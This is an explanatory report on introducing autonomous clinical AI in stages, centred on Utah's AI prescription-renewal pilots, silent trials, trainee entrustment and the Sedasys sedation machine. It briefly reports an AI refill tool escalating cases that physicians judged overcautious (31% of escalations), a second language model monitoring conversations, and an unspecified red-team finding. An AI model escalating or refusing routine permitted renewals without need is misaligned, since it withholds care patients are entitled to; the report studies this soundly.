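# Introducing autonomous clinical tools in stages: supervision, safety evidence and responsibility

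## Autonomous clinical tools and the stages of supervision

An autonomous clinical tool is software whose clinical decisions take effect without a clinician approving the case first. Clinicians used to make these decisions, which can be as modest as renewing a prescription or clearing a normal scan. Health systems and regulators usually start a tool under full human review and reduce the review in stages as evidence accumulates. In a much-discussed American case, Utah has let the company Doctronic test an AI agent that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The pilot covered 192 drugs at launch, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in JAMA Health Forum.

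### One refill request, four ways

Medical Economics (2026) described how the software handles a request in Utah. It checks for red flags, drug interactions and contraindications (reasons not to give a drug). If it finds none, it sends a pharmacy an order for 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. If something looks unusual, it leaves the decision to a clinician.

In a hypothetical case, a patient who has taken lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for years asks for another 90-day supply. A month ago, a different doctor started her on spironolactone, a diuretic. Doctors do prescribe the two together, but the combination can raise the potassium in her blood to a dangerous level, so she needs blood tests, which nobody has ordered. The tool overlooks the new drug and approves the renewal. What happens next depends on the stage of supervision.

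In a silent trial, the tool's approval goes into a research file that the treating clinician cannot see, so it can neither harm nor help the patient. The clinician handles the request in the usual way and may or may not notice the spironolactone. Only the researchers discover the tool's mistake, when they compare the file with the clinicians' actions and the patient's outcome. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a model this way for six months in 2024. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions and that the hospital stored each prediction where no clinician could see it. A refill chatbot fits this stage less well than a model that reads stored data, because it has to interview the patient, which is hard to hide.

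Under prospective review, a clinician checks each decision before it reaches the patient. A physician who opens the lisinopril request and reads the medication list will refuse the renewal and order the blood test, preventing the harm. If she misses the problem, the pharmacist might still catch it. Doctronic's pilot began at this stage. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) assured the state's medical board that a licensed physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy.

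Under retrospective review, the order goes straight to the pharmacy and a clinician checks it after it has taken effect, perhaps within the week. By then the patient has continued taking both drugs. The reviewer can no longer prevent the error, but she can telephone the patient to stop further harm. This helps a good deal when the harm builds slowly, but very little when it comes on within hours. Only the pharmacist and the patient can stop the order before the drug is taken. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies in the state's refill pilots must give pharmacists a direct way to send a doubtful renewal to a physician, but the office also designs the pilots to change pharmacists' work as little as possible. The pharmacist therefore becomes the last professional check, apparently with no extra time to do it.

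In a sampling audit, a clinician checks a fraction of decisions after they are made. If the clinician checks a random 10%, there is a 90% chance that nobody reviews a given patient's renewal. Audits are better at catching repeated mistakes. If the tool overlooks spironolactone in 20 patients, there is about an 88% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. The auditor must still recognise the error, and by then the other patients have already had their tablets.

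### Advice, action and the words for what goes wrong

An advisory tool gives a recommendation to a clinician, who decides, while an autonomous tool makes decisions that take effect without a clinician's approval. The same software can do either, depending on the rules for its use. As long as physicians approve every prescription renewal, Doctronic's system is technically an advisory tool, though it does most of the work. Co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare, in *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, that doctors are still in the loop, "but the AI is still doing all the work".

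Once a tool acts on its own, its limits have to be built into it. A hard stop is a fixed rule that forces the tool to halt and hand the case to a clinician. One example would be a rule against renewing lisinopril for anyone whose medication list includes spironolactone, which would apply regardless of the software's confidence level. Escalation is the handover to a clinician, and it can follow from a hard stop, conflicting information or a patient's request for a human. *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (Axios, 2026) describes an escalation in Salt Lake City, where Doctronic's site refused to refill a normally eligible prescription for a reporter and passed the request to a doctor on video. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells companies to treat escalation as the tool working correctly, and writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating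 less. The second provision matters because every escalation uses a physician's time. Neither a hard stop nor escalation would have protected the lisinopril patient if spironolactone was missing from the record the software read.

If the reviewing physician or the pharmacist catches the faulty renewal, that is a near miss, meaning an error that somebody caught or that by luck did no harm. If the patient takes the tablets for three months and her potassium stays normal, that is also a near miss, though people may well never find out about it. If her potassium climbs and she is hospitalised, that is an adverse event, meaning harm to a patient during care, whether or not the tool caused it. A dizzy spell from a correctly renewed dose is also an adverse event. An incident is an adverse event or near miss that meets a programme's reporting definition.

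Institutions define these terms differently. The Australasian College for Emergency Medicine (ACEM) and Hamad Medical Corporation in Qatar reserve "near miss" for an incident that never reached the patient. Both would classify what happened in the three lucky months as a "no harm incident". *Patient Safety Definitions*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), treats near misses as separate from incidents. A claim that a pilot had no incidents therefore means little without the pilot's definition of "incident".

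### The trainee

Medicine already has an established way to let trainees treat patients before anyone is sure of their competence. The *Guide to the Common Program Requirements*, from the ACGME, which accredits residency programmes in the United States, sets out three levels of supervision. Under direct supervision, the supervising physician is in the room for the key parts of the encounter or follows it live by video. Under indirect supervision, the physician is not watching but is immediately available. Under oversight, the physician reviews the resident's care afterwards and gives feedback. First-year residents start under direct supervision, and the programme director gives them more authority based on specific criteria.

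Olle ten Cate, an education researcher in Utrecht, applied a finer scale to single tasks. In his scheme, a supervisor judges how much supervision a trainee needs for one "entrustable professional activity", such as a lumbar puncture in a child, rather than the trainee's general ability. *Curriculum development for the workplace using Entrustable Professional Activities (EPAs)* (ten Cate, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes five levels of supervision, which correspond loosely to the ACGME's terms and to the stages for software.

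| ten Cate's level for one task | Nearest ACGME term | Nearest stage for a tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No permission to act | None | Silent trial |
| 2. Acts with a supervisor in the room | Direct supervision | Prospective review |
| 3. Acts with a supervisor quickly available | Indirect supervision | Tool acts and can escalate to a clinician on call |
| 4. Acts with only distant supervision | Oversight | Retrospective review, then sampling audit |
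| 5. Supervises juniors | None | None |

The second row makes the software look better supervised than it is. A supervisor in the room with a trainee sees the patient and notices when the trainee forgets to ask a question. A physician who approves renewals from a queue sees only a recommendation and a record, and both lack whatever the tool failed to ask about.

The comparison fails more seriously in what a record of good work lets us infer. A trainee's competence partly transfers from one task to another. ten Cate and colleagues map competencies against tasks in a grid, and nearly every competency serves several tasks, so a resident who handles lisinopril well has probably shown something about how she will handle other drugs. But residents can be ready in one area and not in another. In *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities*, the share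 of graduating paediatric residents who had reached the level for unsupervised practice ranged from 98% for newborn care to 53% for behavioural and mental health.

Software may stop working well after a change that no trainee would notice. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a model that a team at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto built to tell from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. It scored an AUROC of 0.90 on held-out cases from the original data. (The AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one; 0.50 is no better than random guessing.) The team then ran it silently for five months on new patients at the same hospital, for the same task, and the score fell to 0.50. The new patients were younger and the mix of left and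 right kidneys had shifted, but adjusting for both barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and when the team re-saved the new images as JPEGs, the score rose to about 0.85.

*Entrustment as Assessment* (ten Cate, 2016) lists four conditions for trusting a trainee: ability, integrity, reliability and humility, which means knowing one's limits and asking for help. *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Gin, O’Sullivan and colleagues) adapts the idea to AI tools used in medical education for work like screening applications, not for patient care, and names ability, integrity and benevolence. A refill tool most needs humility, which software has to imitate with escalation rules. These rules work only for problems that a designer foresaw or uncertainty that the software can detect, and the tool that overlooked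 the spironolactone did not detect any uncertainty that could have triggered them.

### The clinical trial

The other model is the drug trial. A new drug is tested first on a few dozen volunteers, then on hundreds of patients, then on thousands, and regulators keep watching for rare harms after it reaches the market. The trial expands only if the previous phase went well enough. Doctronic's original plan was similar. Healthesystems describes a first phase of 250 patients, with review before the order goes out, and a second phase of 1,000 patients, with review afterwards.

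Some researchers want to take the model more literally. *AI as an intervention* argues that developers should judge a clinical AI system as they would a treatment, by its effect on patients' outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes six stages for tools that help choose heart-rhythm drugs. The third stage is a silent evaluation, and the fifth is a randomised trial against ordinary prescribing. Reducing review step by step does not include a comparison group unless somebody adds one, so it cannot by itself show whether patients do better or worse than they would have with their usual doctor.

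Trial phases also assume that each additional patient offers a roughly independent chance to see a side effect, since side effects depend heavily on the individual body. This assumption can fail for software, because a fault repeats in every patient who meets the condition that triggers it. In the Toronto silent trial, the model at its preset threshold labelled all 523 kidneys as obstructed, including the 387 that were not, so for that fault the 523 cases amounted to a single observation. Similarly, a thousand clean cases in one file format would not have revealed a fault that occurs only in the other. A software fault can also spread further than a clinician's mistakes. A careless resident endangers the patients on her own list, while a faulty update can reach every patient of every clinic that runs the tool before the next review.

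### Why stage at all

Two of the reasons for staging, access and clinicians' workload, favour less review. On access, the state said in its announcement, carried by Utah Policy as *Utah and Doctronic announce groundbreaking partnership for AI prescription medication renewals*, that renewals make up roughly 80% of all medication activity and that delays lead to lapses in treatment. Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that a patient can go from first message to a prescription waiting at the pharmacy in under 30 minutes. Renewals also take up a good part of a clinic's day, but full review largely cancels the saving in workload because a physician still has to spend time on each one. These benefits are so far more expected than measured. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it does not yet have robust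 evidence of them.

Rare harms, however, are a reason for caution because early cases may not reveal them. If a tool seriously injures one patient in a thousand, there is a nearly four in five chance that 250 cases will include no such injury. The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine* reports that Utah's Medical Licensing Board did not think staging resolved this concern and called for the pilot's immediate suspension. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told the same newspaper that such pilots will yield valuable data. He also expects that someone will eventually trust a system too early and that patients will probably die as a result.

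One problem with staging is that the evidence for removing supervision is collected while supervision is changing the results. After about three months of the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no report of a serious safety incident, but a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request during that time. The record therefore reflects the software and the practitioner together, and one would expect the same record from a good tool or from a mediocre tool with attentive reviewers. Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the system's recommendations to renew over the first five months. Acting alone, the tool would have sent the other 9% to a pharmacy. Some of those disagreements were surely trivial, but the outcomes can't show which ones mattered because the physicians intervened.

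Supervision can also distort the figures less visibly, through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. A reviewer who sees the tool's answer first may drift into accepting it, which raises the agreement rate without making the tool any better. A silent trial avoids both effects because clinicians decide without seeing the output. But Tikhomirov and colleagues, in *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, found no formal guidelines for running one, and relatively few of the 75 studies they reviewed reported checking outputs against what was clinically true of the patients. Even a well-run silent trial leaves out what happens once people act on the output, such as a pharmacist querying an order or a patient misreading a refusal. Retrospective review is the first stage at which anyone can observe the tool acting alone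 on patients, and any errors found at that stage have already reached them.

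## Utah's prescribing pilots: the stages and the tests for moving on

Five companies have agreements with Utah that let software do licensed clinical work. Software from Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The other two tools start treatment. Nolla Health's diagnoses and treats low-acuity acne, and Expect Fitness's assesses patients and gives them physical therapy exercises. The state promises each company not to enforce certain licensing rules for a limited time. In return, the company accepts limits on what its software may do and a staged review of its work.

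### From pill bottle to pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms of Doctronic's pilot. Although the title calls it a draft, all the parties had signed it by 24 October 2025. The contract includes the company's proposal, which describes step by step how a request is handled.

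The patient opens a free account. When she asks for a renewal, the software must disclose that it is generative AI, explain how the company will use her data and tell her how to complain to the state. She then proves her identity through an outside service, probably CLEAR or ID.me. This check also prevents her from collecting extra refills under a second account. Doctronic charges $4 for each renewal, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

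Next the patient photographs her pill bottle or an old label. Image-recognition software reads the drug and dose and matches the name on the label to her verified identity. If it can't, the process ends and she gets an email address for technical support. Otherwise, the system looks her up in Surescripts, a network that carries records of dispensed prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a clinician licensed in Utah, so that the software does not renew a dose that another doctor has since changed.

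The clinical questions come next. The software confirms the drug, dose and route, and asks what condition the drug treats and whether it is working. It then asks about side effects, allergies, symptoms, other medicines and supplements, recent changes in her health, and whether she has had the laboratory tests her treatment calls for. Much of this depends on the patient's memory. The lisinopril patient who recently started spironolactone could be harmed at this stage, since both drugs are on Doctronic's list. The Surescripts record might show the second drug if she forgot to mention it, but it would not contain her potassium level.

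The software then either approves the renewal or escalates the case. Triggers for escalation include conflicting information, a patient's request for a human, signs of a complication of the drug, and complexity beyond "predetermined safety thresholds", which the contract does not define. An approved order reaches the pharmacy labeled as AI-generated. After a limited number of refills, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by telehealth. Doctronic logs every decision and has a second language model check every conversation.

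### The drugs it may renew

Doctronic's original formulary, the list of drugs its tool may renew, contains 192 drugs in nine classes, from vitamins and heartburn tablets to antidepressants, blood-pressure drugs and anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. It leaves out controlled substances and injectables. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it also leaves out drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. This seems inconsistent with the list, which includes levothyroxine, metformin, furosemide and spironolactone. Doctors ordinarily monitor patients on these drugs with blood tests. The memorandum itself lists thyroid tests, and kidney tests for people on metformin, as information that can be relevant to a renewal.

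The office wrote the memorandum to decide whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's health record. The Surescripts record lacks blood-pressure readings, test results and new diagnoses. Under the strictest option, Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it retrieved the health record or the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment. The office recommended a less strict rule, under which Doctronic would have to suggest retrieving the record or booking the appointment on the patient's first or second visit. If the patient declined, Doctronic would record the reason and continue the renewal process.

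The office defended the softer rule by arguing that ordinary care often does no better. A Utah pharmacist can already dispense a 30-day emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation, and many clinics approve refills from a queue with little individual review. A strict rule would also exclude some of the people who could benefit most. The office cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The memorandum also contains a good counterargument, that past results matter most in the long-term treatment of chronic disease, which is the work Doctronic does. A pharmacist or emergency doctor at least has the patient in front of them. The office concluded that a strict rule would add little safety because the formulary already excluded the drugs for which a full record matters most. That is doubtful, because the formulary includes spironolactone and metformin.

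Members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards had also objected to particular drugs, and the office proposed new safeguards for several of them:

- Flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, should come off the list, as should any other drug of its kind.
- Before each refill of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the software should ask about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, new use of aspirin or similar painkillers, and invasive procedures. Any "yes" should send the case to a physician. The first fill should last 30 days, with a physician visit at about day 90 and reviews twice a year after that. Current laboratory values should be on file before any release.
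- The software should never renew a short tapering course of a steroid such as prednisone by itself. Patients on long-term prednisone should see a physician at day 60 and every quarter afterwards.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, should have a basic blood panel on file within 30 days of the first refill and see a physician at day 90.

These proposals leave ticagrelor out of the bleeding questions, although it is on the formulary and also raises the risk of bleeding. They include a blood test for chlorthalidone but not for furosemide, torsemide or hydrochlorothiazide, diuretics that can also disturb electrolytes.

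It is unclear how much of this took effect. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy confirms in its FAQ that it removed flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache tablets. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists improved health-record requirements and "clarification of process on certain drugs" but gives no details.

Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company left all injectables off the list for safety but would like to add some, such as diabetes drugs, once the system has proved safe. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar who sits on the state's advisory group, has warned about such "scope creep". TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises her argument that a vendor may be able to change a tool significantly after its adoption without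 the scrutiny it faced at the start. Under Doctronic's contract, the office's director can amend the proposal in writing after consulting the licensing division.

### Five sets of terms

Doctronic's row in the table below is based on its signed agreement and the state's later changes to it. The other rows are based on the state's published summaries, including the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's comparison of Legion with Doctronic. Legion's rule on psychiatric hospitalisation comes from PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*.

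| Company | Scope | Exclusions | Cases per stage and type of review | Advancement criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals from a list that began with 192 drugs | New prescriptions, changes to treatment, controlled substances, injectables | 250 prescriptions in each medication group: prospective review. Next 1,000 patients: retrospective review of every decision. Then a monthly audit of 5–10% | Benchmarks without numerical pass marks; state approval to leave the first stage |
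| Legion Health | Renewals of maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as SSRIs | New prescriptions, dose changes, controlled substances, benzodiazepines, antipsychotics; patients with a psychiatric hospitalisation in the past year | 250 requests: prospective review. Next 1,000: retrospective review. Then a monthly random audit | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
| August AI | Renewals for stable patients | New prescriptions, dose changes, controlled substances | Prospective review of every recommended renewal, after which the tool may send orders directly; no case numbers in the state's FAQ | Benchmarks in its own agreement |
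| Nolla Health | Diagnosis of low-acuity acne and treatment with topical drugs | Patients under 18; severe or nodulocystic acne; pregnancy and breastfeeding; organ impairment; all oral drugs | Two physicians approve every prescription in advance, then weekly retrospective review, then a monthly audit of at least 10% | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases" |
| Expect Fitness | Assessment, symptom screening and conservative physical therapy exercises | Anything beyond that scope | Human oversight at launch; the stages in the FAQ concern prescriptions, which this tool does not issue | No figure in the FAQ |

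Legion's pass mark is the strictest. The software must agree with the reviewing physician on over 98% of 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and then on over 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most nine. The state also requires an immediate handover to a clinician for a list of triggers, including suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects, pregnancy, or a request from the patient.

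Nolla's 95% threshold is looser, even though its software does the riskier job of diagnosing a condition and choosing a treatment. The state compensates by requiring two independent physicians to approve each prescription in the first stage and by limiting the drugs to creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, which rarely do lasting harm. The 95% threshold leaves room for disagreement because two dermatologists may reasonably choose different creams for the same face. But a single missed hard stop, such as prescribing tretinoin to a pregnant woman, blocks the tool from advancing. Legion's published criteria have no separate test for hard stops, so a harmless difference of opinion and a dangerous miss each count as one disagreement.

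Doctronic's agreement lists measures for each phase but sets no pass mark for any of them. In the first phase, the measures are the share of requests the software approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often orders reach the pharmacy. The second phase adds the rates at which patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and the third adds patient satisfaction and speed. Doctronic must also report any adverse health outcome it learns of, but the agreement sets no limit on these for deciding whether the tool moves on.

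The office now describes a numerical agreement rate as a typical condition for advancing, and says that missing a benchmark stops the advance. Legion signed its agreement in mid-March 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. That was about five months after Doctronic, so the state may have become stricter in the meantime. Still, the two companies face different requirements for renewing antidepressants. Legion's patients must be under a psychiatrist's care, and its software has to meet a strict numerical standard before physicians stop checking its orders in advance. Doctronic's contract has neither condition, although its formulary includes five SSRI antidepressants, among them sertraline and fluoxetine.

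Press accounts of Doctronic's stages differ from the signed agreement. Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would check a 10% sample in the second phase, and Becker's Hospital Review reported that the software would handle renewals autonomously once it passed the first threshold. Under the agreement, physicians still review every decision in the second phase, which covers the next 1,000 patients, but they do so later than in the first phase. Sampling begins in the third phase.

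### Why 250 became 250 per group

Under the signed agreement, physicians were to check renewals in advance for the first 250 patients, whatever drugs they took. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since changed this rule so that each medication group advances separately, after 250 filled prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The change may date from the pilot's first weeks, since Becker's Hospital Review already described the threshold as 250 per medication class in January 2026.

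The office gives no reason in its FAQ, but one may be that 250 patients are too few to cover 192 drugs. Spread evenly, they come to little more than one per drug, and requests would not spread evenly, because far more people take lisinopril than flecainide. If one request in a hundred were for an anticoagulant, the first 250 would include two or three. After that, every anticoagulant renewal could have gone to the pharmacy without prior review on the basis of those two or three requests.

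Under the new rule, physicians may have to check many more prescriptions in advance. The FAQ doesn't define "medication group", but if the groups are the formulary's nine classes, the total would be 2,250 prescriptions, or 250 per group. Small groups may never reach 250 before the agreement ends. Physicians would then keep checking those drugs in advance, which seems right given how little evidence there would be for them.

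The same problem could still arise within a group. The cardiovascular class contains about 40 drugs, and a few common ones, such as atorvastatin and lisinopril, could easily make up most of the 250 prescriptions. Prospective review would then end for spironolactone too. The anticoagulant class also includes aspirin, so a long run of aspirin renewals could in principle end prospective review for apixaban. Requiring a minimum number of cases for each of the riskier drugs would fix this but would slow the pilot.

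The unit of counting has also changed, from patients in the contract to filled prescriptions in the FAQ, so a patient who renews two drugs in the same group now counts twice. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription, so 250 prescriptions may represent considerably fewer than 250 people. It is unclear from the FAQ whether the second phase's 1,000 patients have become 1,000 per group.

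### Five months of results

In May 2026 the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew. In the remaining 9%, the first physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. Either the first or the second reviewer found renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended cases. Physicians judged 31% of the escalations overcautious.

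Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget reports how many cases the data sheet covers, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Applied to 100 requests, the percentages mean that the software would recommend 72 renewals and escalate the other 28. The first physician would accept about 66 of the renewals and question six or seven. The second physician would side with the software on about four of those, leaving two that neither physician would approve without more information. Physicians would consider about 19 of the escalations justified and nine unnecessary. On first review, physicians would therefore agree with the software's choice in about 85 of the 100 requests.

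A second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had questioned the renewal, so this step could raise the agreement rate to 97% but never lower it. Both physicians also judged the renewal on the information that the software had collected. If Legion counts agreement on a first reading, the 91% figure is probably a fairer comparison with its pass mark. Legion's limit is four disagreements in 250 recommendations, whereas a 91% agreement rate would produce 22 or 23 and a 97% rate seven or eight.

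It is also well below the figure Doctronic used to promote its software. In its proposal to the state, the company cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The top diagnosis matched in only 81%. Both founders co-wrote the study. It gave little reason to expect 99% agreement on renewals, because advising someone with a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a long-standing prescription is still safe.

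In an earlier update, about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that Doctronic had rated the disagreements involving its own software on a published scale of medical risk, and that no reported case was rated above "minor-to-moderate". According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other, but the slides don't give the figures. A third-party red team (testers who deliberately try to make a system misbehave) identified potential vulnerabilities, though the office judged that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the risk to typical users.

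The company and the state seem to view the overcautious escalations differently. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The office wrote in the data sheet that for a new system "overcaution is appropriate and welcome", and that it was in no hurry to reduce it. Tuning would help patients who now wait for a physician unnecessarily. But it would also change the software that physicians had been checking, and no clause in the contract restarts the count of 250 after such a change. A group could therefore qualify for lighter review partly on the record of an earlier, more cautious version.

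### The end of the first year

Seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in the first phase. In its FAQ as of late October 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains how a medication group can move to the second phase but does not name any group that has done so.

Doctronic's twelve-month term ended on about 24 October 2026. The contract allowed one extension of up to a year, although the office now says it may grant up to two. The company had to request the extension at least 30 days before the term ended, and the FAQ still described any continuation as a decision for the office. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements* page lists no extension between 5 October and 4 November, but the office could have granted one without a press release, so it is unclear whether the pilot has continued. Without an extension,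 Utah's ordinary licensing rules would apply to Doctronic again.

Independent evidence is also not yet available. The five-month figures are based on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. Fierce Healthcare reported that the state had begun an independent review, and the state's slides mention both a third-party evaluation and outside validation of the reported data, but give no results from either. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that on 5 October the state announced new pilots and partnerships with outside evaluators. Approved third parties will now vet new proposals before the state signs anything. For the acne and physical therapy pilots, outside auditors and academic health organisations are also to examine decision logs and test the guardrails.

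*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large local health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the expanded programme. More pilots may follow, since the state asked its medical board in the slides to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

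## What a supervisor nearby must be able to do

A common safeguard for an autonomous tool is a clinician close by who can step in. This helps only if she can finish the rescue before the harm becomes permanent. She has to notice the error, get to the patient and do something that works, so the condition is:

time to notice + time to reach the patient + time to act < time from error to lasting harm

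Moving the supervisor closer shortens only the second term.

### Minutes, hours and weeks

The table applies the condition to three errors, using rough estimates.

| Error | Time available | To notice | To act | Left for reaching the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much sedative, and the patient stops breathing | 4 minutes | 30 seconds | 1 minute | 2.5 minutes |
| Too much insulin, and blood sugar falls | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
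| A wrong refill, with weekly review | 14 days | Up to 7 days | 1 day | 6 days |

The brain can go without oxygen for roughly four minutes before permanent injury begins. A patient who has been breathing extra oxygen has somewhat longer. Two and a half minutes is enough time for an anaesthetist down the corridor to help, but one across a large hospital would arrive too late unless somebody at the bedside keeps the patient breathing.

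The insulin row is based on a glucose sensor that sounds an alarm at 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L) and a glucose level that is falling by 1 mg/dL a minute. After 30 minutes the level reaches 40, when many people are confused or unconscious and cannot safely swallow sugar. Permanent brain damage usually takes much longer, but this is about the last point when the patient can treat herself. The sensor reading lags blood glucose by about five minutes and sugar takes about 15 minutes to work, which leaves about ten minutes for a supervisor to arrive, so the supervisor could sleep on another floor. If the level falls twice as fast, it reaches 40 in only 15 minutes, and sugar would work too late even if a nurse beside the bed gave it. The patient would need an injection of glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar. Setting the alarm at 100 instead would restore the ten minutes but cause more false alarms.

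Rescuing the patient on lisinopril and spironolactone takes a telephone call and a blood test, so her reviewer could work in another state. How long her case waits in the queue matters more, because if her potassium becomes dangerous on day five, a weekly review may come too late.

The refill error is also the hardest of the three to notice, because no alarm sounds when a medication list is incomplete, as one does when a monitored patient stops breathing. If automation bias keeps the reviewer from noticing the error, they can't correct it, however close they are.

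### Sedasys

Sedasys was a machine that gave the sedative propofol during colonoscopy and upper endoscopy, in which a doctor examines the stomach with a camera. Under propofol's American label, only people trained in general anaesthesia may give it. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a Johnson & Johnson company, wanted a gastroenterologist and a nurse to be able to give it. Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) for the SEDASYS System* put the number of candidates for these procedures in the United States at 15 million.

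*Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (US Food and Drug Administration, 2013) describes how the machine worked. The machine measured oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and tested whether the patient was awake by prompting her to squeeze a handset. If her oxygen saturation fell to 92%, the machine paused the drug, then resumed at a lower rate once the alarm cleared. If she stopped breathing or her oxygen fell further, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it by hand. The machine therefore began the rescue itself, within seconds. But clinicians could press a button for an extra dose, even during an alarm, as long as 90 seconds had passed since the last dose. In the main trial, they used it in 77% of colonoscopies.

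Ethicon removed the anaesthetist in steps. Two small studies enrolled 96 patients in total. In the first stage of each, an anaesthetist operated the machine. In the second stage, the gastroenterologist and nurse operated it with an anaesthetist present. The pivotal trial, on which the FDA based its decision, then enrolled 1,000 patients at eight sites in 2007 and did not require an anaesthetist to be present.

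That trial compared Sedasys with the usual combination of midazolam and an opioid. Its main measure combined how often, how long and how far a patient's oxygen saturation fell below 90%. Colonoscopy patients averaged 17.8 on this measure with Sedasys and 98.8 with the usual drugs, and 5% of Sedasys patients had such a fall, against 15% of the others. In upper endoscopy the difference was smaller and could have been chance. Worryingly, 12 of the 496 Sedasys patients (2.4%) became more deeply sedated than intended, against 5 of 504 (1.0%) on the usual drugs. This difference could also be chance (a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.08), though one would expect propofol to cause more oversedation. No Sedasys patient died or was admitted to hospital. The longest pause in breathing on Sedasys lasted 124 seconds and the longest fall in oxygen 133 seconds, both within the four minutes.

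An advisory panel voted 8 to 2 for approval with conditions in 2009. But the FDA told Ethicon in February 2010 that the device was not approvable, according to The Hospitalist, and a Federal Register notice from the FDA (2011) cites a formal denial dated 26 October 2010. The objections were mostly about rescue, because the deep episodes meant that a gastroenterologist's team would sometimes have a patient in something close to general anaesthesia, and no study had tested whether the proposed training would prepare the team for it. Ethicon appealed, then withdrew the appeal when the FDA agreed to look again, as The Gray Sheet's *FDA To Re-Open J&J’s Rejected Sedasys PMA Without Dispute Panel Input* reports.

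The FDA approved Sedasys on 3 May 2013, with new simulation-based training and a requirement that an anaesthesia professional be "immediately available", which it defined as being on site to respond to an emergency. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, who chaired the anaesthesiologists' committee that reviewed Sedasys, still found the wording fuzzy, telling Gapinski (2016) that it could mean in the room, within a few minutes or somewhere in the institution. The definition requires the professional to be on site but sets no time limit for reaching the patient. An anaesthetist two floors away would seem to satisfy it but, by the arithmetic above, might arrive too late to be the first rescuer.

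The supervisor could still take over if the nurse could not get air into the patient. But the first two minutes depended on the nurse, and during that time the FDA's other conditions probably did more for safety than having a supervisor nearby. They required the person giving the sedation to be trained in managing a blocked airway and to take no part in the procedure itself.

The FDA ordered two studies to find out whether it could drop the restriction. One would record the response to every alarm in 866 patients, and a single confirmed failure to respond would keep the restriction in place. The other would count how often an anaesthetist had to rescue a patient by hand among 7,430 patients, to show that the rate was no higher than one in 1,000. Two such rescues would keep the restriction in place, as would one caused by poor training. The FDA lists both studies as terminated, so it evidently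 never got an answer from them. Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle used the machine in more than 8,000 procedures, but its head of gastroenterology told Gapinski about efficiency and patient satisfaction and gave no count of rescues.

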